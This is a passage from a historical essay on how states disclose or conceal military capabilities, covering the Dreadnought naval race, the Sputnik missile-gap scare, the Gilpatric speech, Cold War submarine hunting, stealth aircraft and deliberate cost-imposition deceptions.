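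Seligmann is less convincing about how well the Admiralty filtered its sources. The Admiralty distrusted H. H. Mulliner, the manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, because his company would profit from a larger navy. But Vickers stood to profit too, and the Admiralty trusted Dawson, presumably because he had been a naval officer. Dawson was right about the two early contracts, so his interest in the outcome did not make the report false, though it may have made him keener to go out on the ice.

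The Admiralty's position was somewhere between the secrecy and the publicity that Emery-Xu and colleagues model. It knew a great deal but happened to lack the information that would have reassured it.

### Which enemy Britain had in mind

Historians disagree about when Britain began to build against Germany. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, argues that the Admiralty noticed the German programme early, but that until well after 1906 fears of France and Russia, shortage of money and the defence of a worldwide empire influenced its policy more. In Bönker's view, Germany became a primary concern only after Germany's naval laws of 1906 and 1908, Russia's defeat by Japan, and Britain's agreements with France and Russia.

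Some historians go further and argue that the German fleet never troubled the Admiralty much. France had been building fast armoured cruisers since 1890 to raid British trade, while Germany had few. Fisher planned to protect Britain's coasts with submarines and torpedo craft, and its trade routes with fast, powerful cruisers. The budget that paid for Dreadnought originally included four armoured cruisers and no other battleships. On this view, Germany's battleships could do little harm as long as the Royal Navy kept them confined to the North Sea, and public alarm about them was mainly useful for winning money from the Treasury.

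In an essay for the centenary of the Battle of Jutland, Seligmann rejects this account. Japan had destroyed the Russian navy by 1905, and British naval intelligence had been studying the danger from Germany since the start of the century. Britain's old naval bases faced France. Much of its east coast had few defences, and parts of it were closer to German ports than to British ones. By August 1914 the Royal Navy had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships, not counting battle cruisers, and Seligmann points out that it stationed them all in the North Sea facing Germany.

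That last argument is strong for the years after 1908 but weak for 1905, since the fleet's position in 1914 cannot show why Fisher ordered its first ship nine years earlier. His threats of 1904 and 1905 are better evidence that he had Germany in mind from the start. But he could have threatened Germany while designing his ships for use against any enemy. Ross's account of the January 1906 committee suggests that priorities changed quickly. With Russia beaten, its members saw Germany, which was building battleships, as the only likely threat in the near future.

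If Bönker is right, Britain built Dreadnought largely for reasons other than sending Germany a message, even if the ship was no less threatening to Tirpitz, who matched it. His account would also mean that in the first years of the race, Germany was building against Britain while Britain was still focused elsewhere.

### How the race ended

The British programme of 1909 persuaded Tirpitz that he was losing, which Dreadnought had not done. In May 1909 he told the head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet that the navy should hold on and hope for better relations, and he stopped talking about further expansion. But he would not accept a two-to-one British advantage, and he still hoped that events would let him fill the gap in building planned for 1912. After Germany's diplomatic defeat over Morocco in 1911, he obtained another navy law in 1912, and Haldane's mission to Berlin that year brought no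 agreement.

Britain's greater ability to raise money decided the race. Lloyd George paid for the eight ships and for old-age pensions with new taxes that fell mostly on the rich, though the House of Lords set off a constitutional crisis by rejecting the budget. In Germany, the Conservatives voted down Bülow's tax reform, and he resigned in July 1909. Critics inside and outside the German government argued that Britain could always afford to build more ships, and that Germany should spend its money on the army.

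Bönker considers Germany to have lost the race almost as soon as it began in earnest, although its naval leaders were slow to admit it. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction, and Germany had 26.

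## Sputnik and the missile gap

Half a century after the British Admiralty overestimated Germany's shipyards, the United States made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles. After the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit on 4 October 1957, many Americans believed for almost four years that a Soviet lead in missiles, the "missile gap", was leaving their country exposed to nuclear attack, though by 1961 the United States had a large lead.

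### What the launch proved

Sputnik was an aluminium ball 22 inches across that weighed about 180 pounds and sent out a radio beep. Soviet engineers launched it on a version of the R-7, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) meant to carry a nuclear warhead as far as the United States. The R-7 had made its first successful flight six weeks earlier. Radio stations around the world picked up the satellite's signal, so nobody could seriously doubt that the Soviet Union had a very powerful rocket.

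A powerful rocket is only part of a weapon. A warhead has to survive the heat of re-entry and land near its target, whereas a satellite only has to stay in orbit. A missile force also needs factories, launch sites and trained crews. In *The President's News Conference* (1957), held on 9 October, President Dwight Eisenhower accepted that the Russians had fired objects a long way, but said that anyone who didn't know their accuracy knew "nothing at all about their usefulness in warfare". His caution was justified, because the dummy warheads on the R-7's first two successful flights had broken up on the way down.

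The second Sputnik, launched on 3 November with a dog aboard, was much heavier than the first. American analysts calculated from its reported weight that the same rocket could carry a 2,000-pound warhead 5,500 nautical miles, according to *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020), a collection of declassified documents. This showed how powerful the rocket was, but not how many the Soviets had. At a Moscow parade a few days later, the Soviet army displayed several shorter-range missiles for the first time but kept the R-7 out of sight.

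### What Eisenhower knew and the public did not

Eisenhower's government had expected a Soviet satellite. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), an article in the CIA's journal, traces the warnings through declassified records. In December 1955, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 they moved the date up to 1957. On 10 October, CIA director Allen Dulles told the president and his advisers that the launch had come as no surprise, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957).

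David, a curator at the Smithsonian's air and space museum, is less impressed with the agencies, which had no equipment that could detect a launch from Tyuratam, the test range in Kazakhstan where Sputnik was launched. They learned of the first ICBM test from a Soviet news agency, of the second from a remark by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to a French politician, and of Sputnik from the Soviet announcement.

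Both accounts are right about different things, since the agencies had estimated Soviet capabilities well but did not know when the Soviet Union would act. In a 1958 review, the CIA conceded that "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite".

The United States could probably have launched the first satellite. In 1955 the army offered to launch one with its existing Redstone rocket, but the government chose the navy's Vanguard, which still needed two new rocket stages and would take about a year longer. Vanguard promised better scientific instruments and kept the satellite separate from secret missile work. Eisenhower also wanted a peaceful satellite to establish that any country could fly over any other in space, which would clear the way for spy satellites.

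Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite had never been "considered as a race", but some of his advisers had considered it one. In 1954 Richard Bissell of the CIA urged that the United States go first for prestige, and in May 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, a presidential assistant, called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". The policy paper that Eisenhower approved that month also predicted "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for the winner. He had weighed prestige against the other benefits and decided it was worth less.

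Soviet scientists may have encouraged him to take his time. In April 1956 the CIA reported that Leonid Sedov, whom it believed to be the leader of the Soviet programme, had said his country might not have a satellite ready for the international scientific year that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Ryan and Keeley found that CIA analysts could not tell whether Sedov was admitting to difficulties or trying to slow the Americans down.

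At the meeting of 10 October, most of the president's advisers were calm. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, observed that Sputnik had crossed nearly every country on Earth without a protest. American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air* quotes him as telling Eisenhower two days earlier that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally". Eisenhower had then asked him about a reconnaissance satellite. Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, feared that American scientists would be drawn into a race "to accomplish everything before the Russians do". Eisenhower told the group to stand by the existing plan.

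Arthur Larson, head of the government's information agency, disagreed, though he said he wasn't sure he believed his own argument. He argued that repeated defeats like this one would do tremendous damage, so the United States should plan to win the next contest, perhaps by putting a person into orbit or reaching the Moon. Eisenhower answered that the country could not try to outdo the Russians in every field, and that what mattered was a military posture they would respect.

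Few outsiders had heard the warnings. The CIA had briefed only a small circle of senior members of Congress about Soviet satellites, and a congressman who was probably not among them accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch". Most journalists did not believe Eisenhower when he said that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". When he promised that the American satellite would gather better data, Senator Lyndon Johnson mocked him by suggesting that it might have chrome trim and windscreen wipers.

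Eisenhower's confidence came partly from photographs taken by the U-2, a spy plane that had been flying over the Soviet Union since July 1956. In November 1957 Dulles advised him to announce that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites. Eisenhower refused, so Americans who could hear Sputnik on the radio had no comparable evidence to weigh against it.

The photographs might not have settled much at that stage. The U-2 had taken its first good pictures of Tyuratam only on 28 August, and they showed one finished launch area and probably another under construction. The pictures were consistent with a missile still in testing, but they couldn't rule out launch sites elsewhere in such a large country.

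### The American response and its baseline

In the following year the United States created two agencies, passed an education law and spent more on missiles. Several of these measures had a long history.

| Measure | Before Sputnik | After Sputnik | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First satellite | Vanguard planned by the end of 1958, with $110 million approved | Army satellite approved in November 1957 and in orbit on 31 January 1958 | Brought forward |
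| Long-range missiles | ICBM programme at top priority since 1955 | About $1.3 billion in extra defence money requested in January 1958, much of it for missiles, bomber bases and warning systems | Enlarged and brought forward |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | Army, navy and air force each ran their own projects | Pentagon agency for space and other advanced research, February 1958 | New agency, many existing projects |
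| National Defense Education Act | Congress had blocked broader bills for federal aid to schools | About $1 billion over four years, September 1958 | Largely new |
| National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | Aeronautical research committee with about 8,000 staff and $100 million a year | Civilian space agency, October 1958 | Existing core, much larger task |

The satellite budget had already grown fivefold before Sputnik. Eisenhower recounted that the scientists first asked for $22 million, then $66 million when they wanted more instruments, and then $110 million when they realized they needed tracking stations. After Sputnik, the Pentagon let the army prepare the Redstone-based launch it had turned down in 1955. Vanguard exploded on the launch pad in its first attempt in December, and the army's Explorer 1 reached orbit at the end of January. Vanguard reached orbit on 17 March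 1958, well within its original timetable. Letting the army go ahead therefore put a US satellite in orbit about six weeks sooner, although the Vanguard engineers were also under pressure by then, so their launch date is an imperfect baseline.

The missile programme also predated the alarm. The National Security Council discussed the ICBM in September 1955, according to its minutes, after a panel of scientists had warned that the country was vulnerable. Atlas, the first American ICBM, made its first successful flight on 17 December 1957, as Neil McElroy, the secretary of defence, reported in *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*. This was the third test of a missile that had been in development for years, so the ten weeks of alarm after Sputnik can't have contributed much to its success.

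Sputnik led the United States to build more kinds of missile. On 9 October Eisenhower said that a committee was comparing two intermediate-range missiles, the army's Jupiter and the air force's Thor, to choose between them. He complained about the enormous cost of such duplication. Late in November the Pentagon ordered both into production. They could reach the Soviet Union only from allied territory, and the government eventually stationed Thors in Britain and Jupiters in Italy and Turkey. This is as clear a case of escalation as any in the record, because the president had publicly described the plan to choose one missile seven weeks earlier. The navy also brought forward its Polaris submarine missile by more than two years.

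According to the Eisenhower Library, NASA took over the buildings and staff of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which dated from 1915. It also inherited space projects from the armed services, so part of its early budgets paid for work that was already under way. But the old committee had mostly studied aircraft, and within three years NASA was receiving nearly ten times as much money as the committee had. ARPA also began with existing military projects.

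The education act owed more to Sputnik. It paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Supporters of federal aid to education had wanted something like it for years, but many members of Congress thought schools were a matter for the states. Calling the bill a defence measure helped persuade them.

Eisenhower also turned down much of the proposed spending. In November 1957, a committee he had appointed that spring under the businessman Rowan Gaither called for about $44 billion in extra defence spending over several years, more than half of it for fallout shelters. He accepted parts of the report, such as protecting bombers from surprise attack, but never built the national shelter system. The State Department's Office of the Historian lists papers on shelters for a National Security Council meeting as late as March 1958. The policies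 the government adopted therefore understate the American reaction, because the demands were much larger.

### Who benefited from the alarm

Democrats had the most obvious political use for Sputnik. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the air force, had argued for years that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. After the launch, he called for a special session of Congress, a "missile czar" and an end to the ceiling on defence spending. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened hearings in November. At the meeting of 10 October, Vice President Richard Nixon had warned that Congress would demand to know how much each country had spent on missiles.

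The Gaither report was secret, but on 20 December 1957 the Washington Post published its main findings under the headline "Secret Report Sees U.S. in Grave Peril". An editorial note to Livingston's *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* connects the leak to the missile-gap charges of the 1960 presidential election, in which John F. Kennedy accused the Republicans of letting the country fall behind.

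The armed services and their contractors gained as well. The Pentagon ordered both the air force's Thor, built by Douglas, and the army's Jupiter, built by Chrysler, so neither service lost and both companies stayed in work. The air force fought hardest for the Minuteman, an ICBM that could stand ready in an underground silo for years. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986), Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy secretary of defence, said the generals first spoke of several thousand Minutemen and later asked for 2,000, while Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, would recommend only 1,000.

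Gilpatric thought the air force was worried about the navy as well as the Soviet Union, because Polaris might give the navy a lead in long-range missiles. When Kennedy sent his labour secretary, Arthur Goldberg, to settle strikes at the missile bases, air force officers persuaded Goldberg to lobby the president for the number of missiles they wanted. Gilpatric had been under secretary of the air force, and its officers now regarded him as a turncoat.

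Scientists gained money and influence. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became Eisenhower's full-time science adviser in November 1957. But some of those who stood to benefit, including Bronk, had urged Eisenhower not to enter a race.

### Khrushchev's claims and the American estimates

Sputnik made the Soviet Union's other claims easier to believe. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency had said that the country could now send missiles to any part of the world. After the launch Khrushchev declared that bombers belonged in museums. In early 1959 he announced that Soviet factories were producing ICBMs in series, and that November he said, without specifying the type of rocket, that a single plant had turned out 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year.

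American agencies had few ways of checking on the Soviet missile program. Before Sputnik, they expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready in 1960 or 1961. Afterwards they moved the date to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, though this date was only for up to ten prototypes with trained crews. In December 1957, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* concluded that the missile had extremely high priority and that Soviet leaders would want a substantial force as soon as possible. The estimate defined "substantial" as 500 missiles, a number it called arbitrary.

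In October 1957, Dulles told the National Security Council that his agency had seen fewer Soviet heavy bombers than it expected. This was good news if the Soviet Union was weaker than it looked, but a reason for more alarm if it had moved its money from bombers to missiles, as Khrushchev implied when he said bombers belonged in museums.

By early 1960 the agencies had counted 25 long-range Soviet test flights, including two of 6,500 nautical miles into the Pacific. They nevertheless judged that the programme was proceeding in an "orderly" way rather than as a crash effort, according to a *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the Office of the Historian. A later estimate in the same series gave no forecasts beyond 1963 and described those it did give as "highly tentative", a warning that politicians seldom repeated when they quoted such forecasts.

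The services read the same evidence differently. These are the numbers of Soviet ICBMs on launchers that they predicted in 1960, as a May 1961 memorandum, CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), records them:

| Forecast made in 1960 by | For mid-1961 | For mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

The air force, which would receive most of the money for new ICBMs, gave the highest estimates, while the army and navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. This is what one would expect if each service's interests influenced its judgement, but it doesn't prove bad faith. Nobody had yet found a deployed ICBM force to count, so analysts had to base their estimates on what Soviet factories might produce and what Soviet leaders probably wanted. An officer who already feared the worst could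 honestly defend a high estimate.

These estimates of Soviet missile numbers were all too high, partly because the power of the R-7, the rocket that launched Sputnik, was a poor guide to how many the Soviets would deploy. Soviet designers had made the R-7 very large because they expected it to carry a heavy early warhead. Its size gave it ample power to launch satellites but made it a clumsy weapon that took hours to prepare and needed an enormous launch pad. American analysts later inferred that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile.

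Foreigners had confirmed Sputnik's launch, so many believed Khrushchev's claims about missile production, which they could not check. His bluff gave him some influence in disputes over Berlin and the Middle East, but it also helped justify American missiles at a time when the Soviet Union had hardly any ICBMs of its own. Fisher had taken a similar but smaller risk when he let foreign navies believe that Britain could build a battleship in little more than a year.

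### How photographs corrected the estimates

Americans had been through a similar scare over Soviet bombers. According to Gresham, a writer on military history, early U-2 flights exposed it as a myth within weeks. Missiles were harder to find because they could be almost anywhere along thousands of miles of railway. Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, and Eisenhower ended the flights. In August a satellite from the secret Corona programme returned its first film, and that one mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The Soviet Union could not easily object to foreign satellites overhead because it had launched the first one itself.

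In his last message to Congress, in January 1961, Eisenhower said that the bomber gap had always been a fiction and that the missile gap "shows every sign of being the same", as quoted in Weapons and Warfare. Gilpatric told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that he and McNamara had reached the same view by February or March. McNamara told reporters so, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had campaigned on the gap.

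The intelligence agencies took longer to agree on a number. In June 1961 they still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. In September they cut this to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a secret estimate that the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published.

Photographs of the test range showed analysts how the Soviet Union laid out its launch sites, and they then searched for the same layout elsewhere. They found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, including two that nobody had suspected, while many suspected areas contained none. They thought they had good coverage of more than half of the places where ICBMs were most likely to be. The upper figure of 25 allowed for sites they might have missed.

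The air force dissented again, estimating that the Soviet force had about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and would have 250 by mid-1963. The other agencies expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963. Even the air force had cut its forecast for 1963 by almost two-thirds, though its new figure for 1961 was still at least double any other agency's. Later histories generally count only four launchers at the one operational base, Plesetsk, plus the pads at the test range.

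By the end of 1961, the United States had several dozen Atlas missiles, at least 80 Polaris missiles on submarines, and 600 heavy bombers. It was ahead of the Soviet Union, although it had thought it was behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state may invest too much in its own capability if it overestimates its rival's technology.

The same photographs confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO members. Although Khrushchev was bluffing about his power to strike the United States with missiles, he could strike its allies in Western Europe.

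### The Gilpatric speech

Kennedy's government decided to expose the bluff during a crisis over Berlin. In August 1961 East Germany closed the border between East and West Berlin. In *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* (1961), written the following month, CIA deputy director Charles Cabell described a series of Soviet measures meant to increase military strength, display it and show a readiness to use it.

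Gilpatric answered in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October. Kennedy read the text beforehand, his national security adviser McGeorge Bundy drafted parts of it, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk made changes.

Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long extracts from Gilpatric's speech. He said that the United States had hundreds of bombers that could reach the Soviet Union and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles, counting short-range ones. He claimed that the American forces left after a Soviet surprise attack could do at least as much damage as the attack itself. He also said, as quoted in Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman*, that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to accept the Kremlin's boasts. This hinted at the new photographs without mentioning satellites.

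Soviet leaders already had a good idea of how many bombers the United States had, and they knew how few ICBMs they had themselves. They learned from the speech that the Americans also knew how small the Soviet ICBM force was and were willing to say so. The speech therefore revealed an intelligence capability as much as a military one. It also reached European governments that had taken Soviet rocket threats seriously.

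Allied governments were a large part of the intended audience for Gilpatric's speech. He recalled in 1986 that he wanted to convince the Soviet Union that the United States would meet any challenge in Berlin, and to persuade NATO allies to build up their conventional forces. He flew to Europe straight afterwards and found that his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers went more easily. This is his own judgement 25 years later, but it is plausible, because an ally that believes the United States has fallen behind has less reason to spend money on a strategy that depends on American protection.

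It is harder to show that the speech deterred Khrushchev. He had threatened to sign a treaty with East Germany by the end of the year, which would have put Western access to Berlin in doubt. He dropped that deadline on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested, but Khrushchev had also announced that test on 17 October, so it was not a reply to the speech.

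In the same speech, Gilpatric said that the government had speeded up deliveries of Polaris submarines and enlarged the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. McNamara explained in 1967 that although the Soviet Union had only a small stock of ICBMs in 1961, it had the technology and industry to build many more. That was a reasonable worry, but it also gave the government a reason to keep most of a programme that it had first defended by pointing to a gap. Soviet planners had to prepare for the missiles that the United States was building, whatever the Americans believed about the Soviet arsenal.

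### Did the speech help to cause the Cuban crisis?

In May 1962, seven months after the speech, Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba. A U-2 photographed them in October, and the confrontation that followed brought the two countries closer to nuclear war than they had ever been.

The argument for a link begins with the Soviet Union's shortage of long-range missiles. It had hundreds of medium-range missiles that could not reach the United States from Soviet territory, and very few missiles that could. From Cuba, the medium-range missiles would threaten much of the American mainland. Khrushchev planned to put 40 launchers there, more than the total number of ICBM launchers American agencies had estimated he had a year earlier. While foreigners believed his claims, he could wait for the smaller ICBM that his engineers were still developing. On this argument, he could no longer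 wait after Gilpatric's speech, so he looked for a quick substitute.

Daniel Ellsberg, a strategic analyst, worked on a draft of the speech. In *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961* (2022), an online extract from his memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, he accepts some of the blame for "greasing the skids" towards the crisis. His regret over his own part suggests he is sincere, but he had no special knowledge of what Khrushchev was thinking.

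Khrushchev said he sent the missiles to protect Cuba. The United States had backed an invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and after it failed, the CIA began a campaign of sabotage. This explains why he chose Cuba and why its leader, Fidel Castro, agreed, but it explains the choice of weapons less well. A garrison of Soviet troops would have made another invasion very risky for the Americans, even without missiles that could reach Washington.

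The Jupiter missiles in Turkey offer another explanation. They became operational in early 1962, close to the Soviet border, and Khrushchev often complained about them. He may have wanted to put the Americans in the same position, or to have something to trade. Kennedy did secretly promise to remove the Jupiters as part of the settlement. If they mattered, the cause of the crisis goes back to the alarm of 1957, when the Pentagon ordered both of its intermediate-range missiles instead of choosing one.

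Gilpatric thought the missiles were mainly about Berlin. He told interviewers for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he had regarded them as a tactical step that would greatly complicate American policy in NATO and Berlin, not as a major strategic move. He had an obvious interest in an explanation that did not blame his speech. Still, the two explanations overlap, since Khrushchev had used his supposed missile strength to put pressure on Berlin and may have wanted to replace it.

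The type and number of missiles make it likely that the nuclear balance was a large part of Khrushchev's motive. It is much less clear that Gilpatric's speech was part of it, because the balance would have been just as bad for Khrushchev without it. Atlas and Polaris missiles were already in place, and more were coming. Newspapers had already reported McNamara's February 1961 remark to the press, and Gilpatric described his speech as the last of several by officials. At most, the speech probably made an existing weakness more urgent by making it public.

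Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, and the Soviet Union then built ICBMs at home on a scale the Americans did not foresee. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, a history of the agency's estimates, concludes that in the 1960s CIA analysts underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Part of that increase would have come anyway. In September 1961, a month before Gilpatric spoke, American agencies already believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as possible.

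## Disclosures credited with restraining or diverting a rival

Supporters of showing strength cite less dramatic episodes than Dreadnought and Sputnik, mostly from the later Cold War, in which American disclosures supposedly made Soviet leaders hold back, make concessions or waste money. In each case, Soviet leaders may have acted because they feared American strength, lacked the money to respond, or had reasons of their own.

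### When a secret is worth giving away

Unlike a tank, a method of jamming missiles may stop working once the enemy learns which weakness it exploits. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long call capabilities like this clandestine. Secrecy protects their value in war, but they give a rival no reason to be more careful if it doesn't know about them.

In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long argue that a state in a long peacetime competition is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it could replace that capability and doubts that its rival can counter it. Their earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), gives an example of revealing and one of concealing. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence radio, to show that Moscow was lying. The interception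 method was ordinary, and changing codes and procedures would have been expensive for the Soviet air defences. But the United States kept quiet about CANOPY WING, an alleged electronic method of disrupting Soviet military command, because Soviet engineers could probably have fixed the weakness it exploited fairly easily.

### Hunting missile submarines

Green and Long test their account on the American hunt for Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s these submarines were noisy, and their short-range missiles forced them to patrol near the American coast. The US Navy tracked them very successfully and kept this secret because it feared the Soviet Union would build quieter ones. A spy ring then revealed the secret to the Soviet Union, which took countermeasures, and the navy needed years to recover part of what it had lost.

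By the 1980s American officials were threatening the submarines openly. In 1985 the navy secretary, John Lehman, said that American submarines would attack them "in the first five minutes of the war". An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) described all but the newest of them as detectable and targetable. The navy still waited until 2000 to release details of how it had followed them.

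*Conceal or Reveal?* presents the submarine case as confirmation of the theory, but a simpler explanation for the openness of the 1980s is that the secret had lost much of its value. Spies had already sold it, and the first really quiet Soviet nuclear submarines were entering service.

The Soviet navy seems to have begun diverting attack submarines to protect its missile submarines before the American threats, although the diversion looks like a success for revealing strength. The missile submarines increasingly stayed in "bastions", waters near home where ships and aircraft could protect them. Attack submarines guarding a bastion could not sink convoys on their way to Europe. In CIMSEC's *Mike McDevitt on the Strategic Studies Group and Connecting Strategy with Programming*, McDevitt recalls that the American navy's strategy relied on intelligence that Soviet submarines would be protecting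 the missile boats anyway. Ford and Rosenberg, in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, likewise credit intelligence with leading the navy to rethink how it would fight. Longer-range missiles also allowed the Soviet boats to stay near home regardless of what the Americans announced.

Moscow also didn't need Lehman to tell it that its ballistic missile submarines were in danger. The Center for Naval Analyses research memorandum *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official American statements since 1970 would have led any reasonable analyst to expect attacks on them. The political scientist Barry Posen, interviewed for CIMSEC's *1980s Maritime Strategy Series*, thinks the Soviets knew exactly what the US Navy would do, partly through spies. He knows of no study of Soviet archives that shows whether the threat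 deterred anyone. At the time, he feared the threat would make a war harder to control. The Soviet navy clearly adapted to being hunted, but that doesn't show that it gave up a plan to attack.

In *Article Review 145*, James Holmes of the US Naval War College (2020) finds the theory useful but too rigid. He argues that a state can reveal and conceal at once, by showing that it can sink ships at a certain range while hiding how the missile works. Crews who can't practise with a weapon because it is secret may also use it badly. Holmes borrows a warning from the strategist Edward Luttwak that appearances can mislead. Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships looked dull because their better weapons were hidden in their hulls, so an observer may be more impressed by the navy with the worse weapons.

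David Allison and Stephen Herzog discussed another problem in *Correspondence* (2020), a published exchange with Green and Long about the risks of technological diffusion (the spread of a technology to other countries). A rival that cannot counter a weapon may still learn that the weapon is worth copying, as AI developers learned that GPT-3 was. A state that considers only how soon its rival could find a countermeasure would overlook this risk.

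### Stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft are a better case for disclosure, because American intelligence had good reason to think that the Soviet Union could not respond quickly. The main account is *Selective Disclosure* (2020) by Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute. *Selective Disclosure* traces how the United States hid the F-117 attack aircraft and the B-2 bomber from radar and, with mixed success, from the public.

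| Date | What became known or happened |
|---|---|
| June 1975 | Aviation Week reports research on aircraft that could escape radar |
| August 1980 | Defence secretary Harold Brown announces that stealth technology exists |
| October 1983 | F-117 enters service in secret |
| November 1988 | Pentagon unveils the F-117 and, twelve days later, displays the B-2 |

Influencing Moscow seems to have played little part in either announcement. Brown spoke during an election campaign, when the Carter administration was being criticized for cancelling the B-1 bomber, and the F-117 would soon need a budget too large to hide. The Reagan administration had accused Carter of playing politics with the secret, so it waited until just after the 1988 election to make its announcement.

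After the F-117 entered service, the Soviet military increased its air-defence budget by 8% annually, according to Mahnken. It bought new radars, missiles and interceptors. The increase is hard to attribute to the official unveiling because it began while the aircraft was still secret. Soviet planners could have been reacting to Brown's announcement, press reports or espionage. In 1981 the FBI found that an engineer had sold the Soviets information about the B-2's radar. They also faced the revived B-1, an openly developed bomber that flew low to get under their radar.

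The Soviet Union had also long spent heavily on air defence, and until the early 1960s it spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons. In 1987 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told Congress that America's ability to penetrate Soviet airspace had already forced Moscow to invest the equivalent of more than $120 billion in air defences. But Weinberger was asking for money, and his figure doesn't separate what Soviet leaders spent because of American bombers from what they would have spent anyway.

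The evidence that the Soviet Union could not catch up is stronger. In 1985 American intelligence agencies estimated that stealth aircraft could penetrate Soviet defences for at least another decade. Soviet sensors and data processing were too limited, replacing the huge defence network would be expensive, and developing a new system took about ten years. The agencies were well placed to judge because Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar designer, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985.

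Green and Long think deception also helped. The United States apparently let Soviet intelligence learn that stealth worked while feeding it misleading technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could detect stealth aircraft. However, much of the account comes from one of the deception's chief architects at the CIA, who had reason to judge it favorably. The weaknesses listed in the 1985 estimate could also explain the Soviet failure without any deception.

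Stealth therefore probably pushed some Soviet money into defence, though nobody has shown that it stopped the Soviet Union from doing anything it had planned. It was also expensive for the Americans. Secrecy alone added perhaps 10 to 15% to the cost of the B-2, and the air force got 21 of the 132 it wanted.

### Making a rival spend on the wrong things

In Mahnken's framework, a state can disclose a weapon to provoke a reaction from its rival, a strategy that strategists call cost imposition. The state shows a weapon that its rival will find expensive to counter, so that the rival has less to spend on anything more dangerous. More spending by the rival counts as success, though it would count as failure in an ordinary attempt at deterrence.

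Revealing a weapon can divert a rival even if the weapon is never deployed. In the late 1950s and 1960s the United States worked on several very fast, high-flying aircraft, including the XB-70 bomber. The Soviet Union responded with two expensive programmes, the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 anti-aircraft missile. The United States never deployed most of the aircraft, and its bombers switched to flying low, where the new Soviet defences were of little use. Mahnken calls such projects dead ends and suggests that the Pentagon could reveal old ones on purpose. But the XB-70 doesn't show that a government can plan such a diversion, because the United States set out to build a bomber and later changed its mind.

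A rival may also waste effort without encouragement. A study by IDA, an American defence research institute, describes two small nuclear weapons that the US Army developed for Europe, a demolition charge and the Davy Crockett recoilless rifle. American troops found in exercises that both were almost useless, yet the Soviets became convinced they were highly effective.

The clearest deliberate attempt to divert a rival was the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of four tests in 1983 and 1984 of an interceptor meant to hit an incoming warhead. The planners intended to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. At first they wanted to hide how American missile defence was progressing, and later they wanted to make the Soviet Union spend money on a response.

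The deception never worked as planned because the first three interceptors missed by too much. Before the fourth test, the team removed the explosive and made the target easier for the interceptor's heat sensors to find, and officials reported a hit. Congress's auditors, whose report Mahnken cites, concluded in 1994 that the deception plan had not affected that result. The plan was hard to run, and the Pentagon dropped it partly because discovery would have damaged the reputation for technical superiority that it was trying to exploit. A test that misleads a rival can also mislead the legislators who fund it. The New York Times reported in 1993 that this one had fooled Congress as well as the Kremlin.

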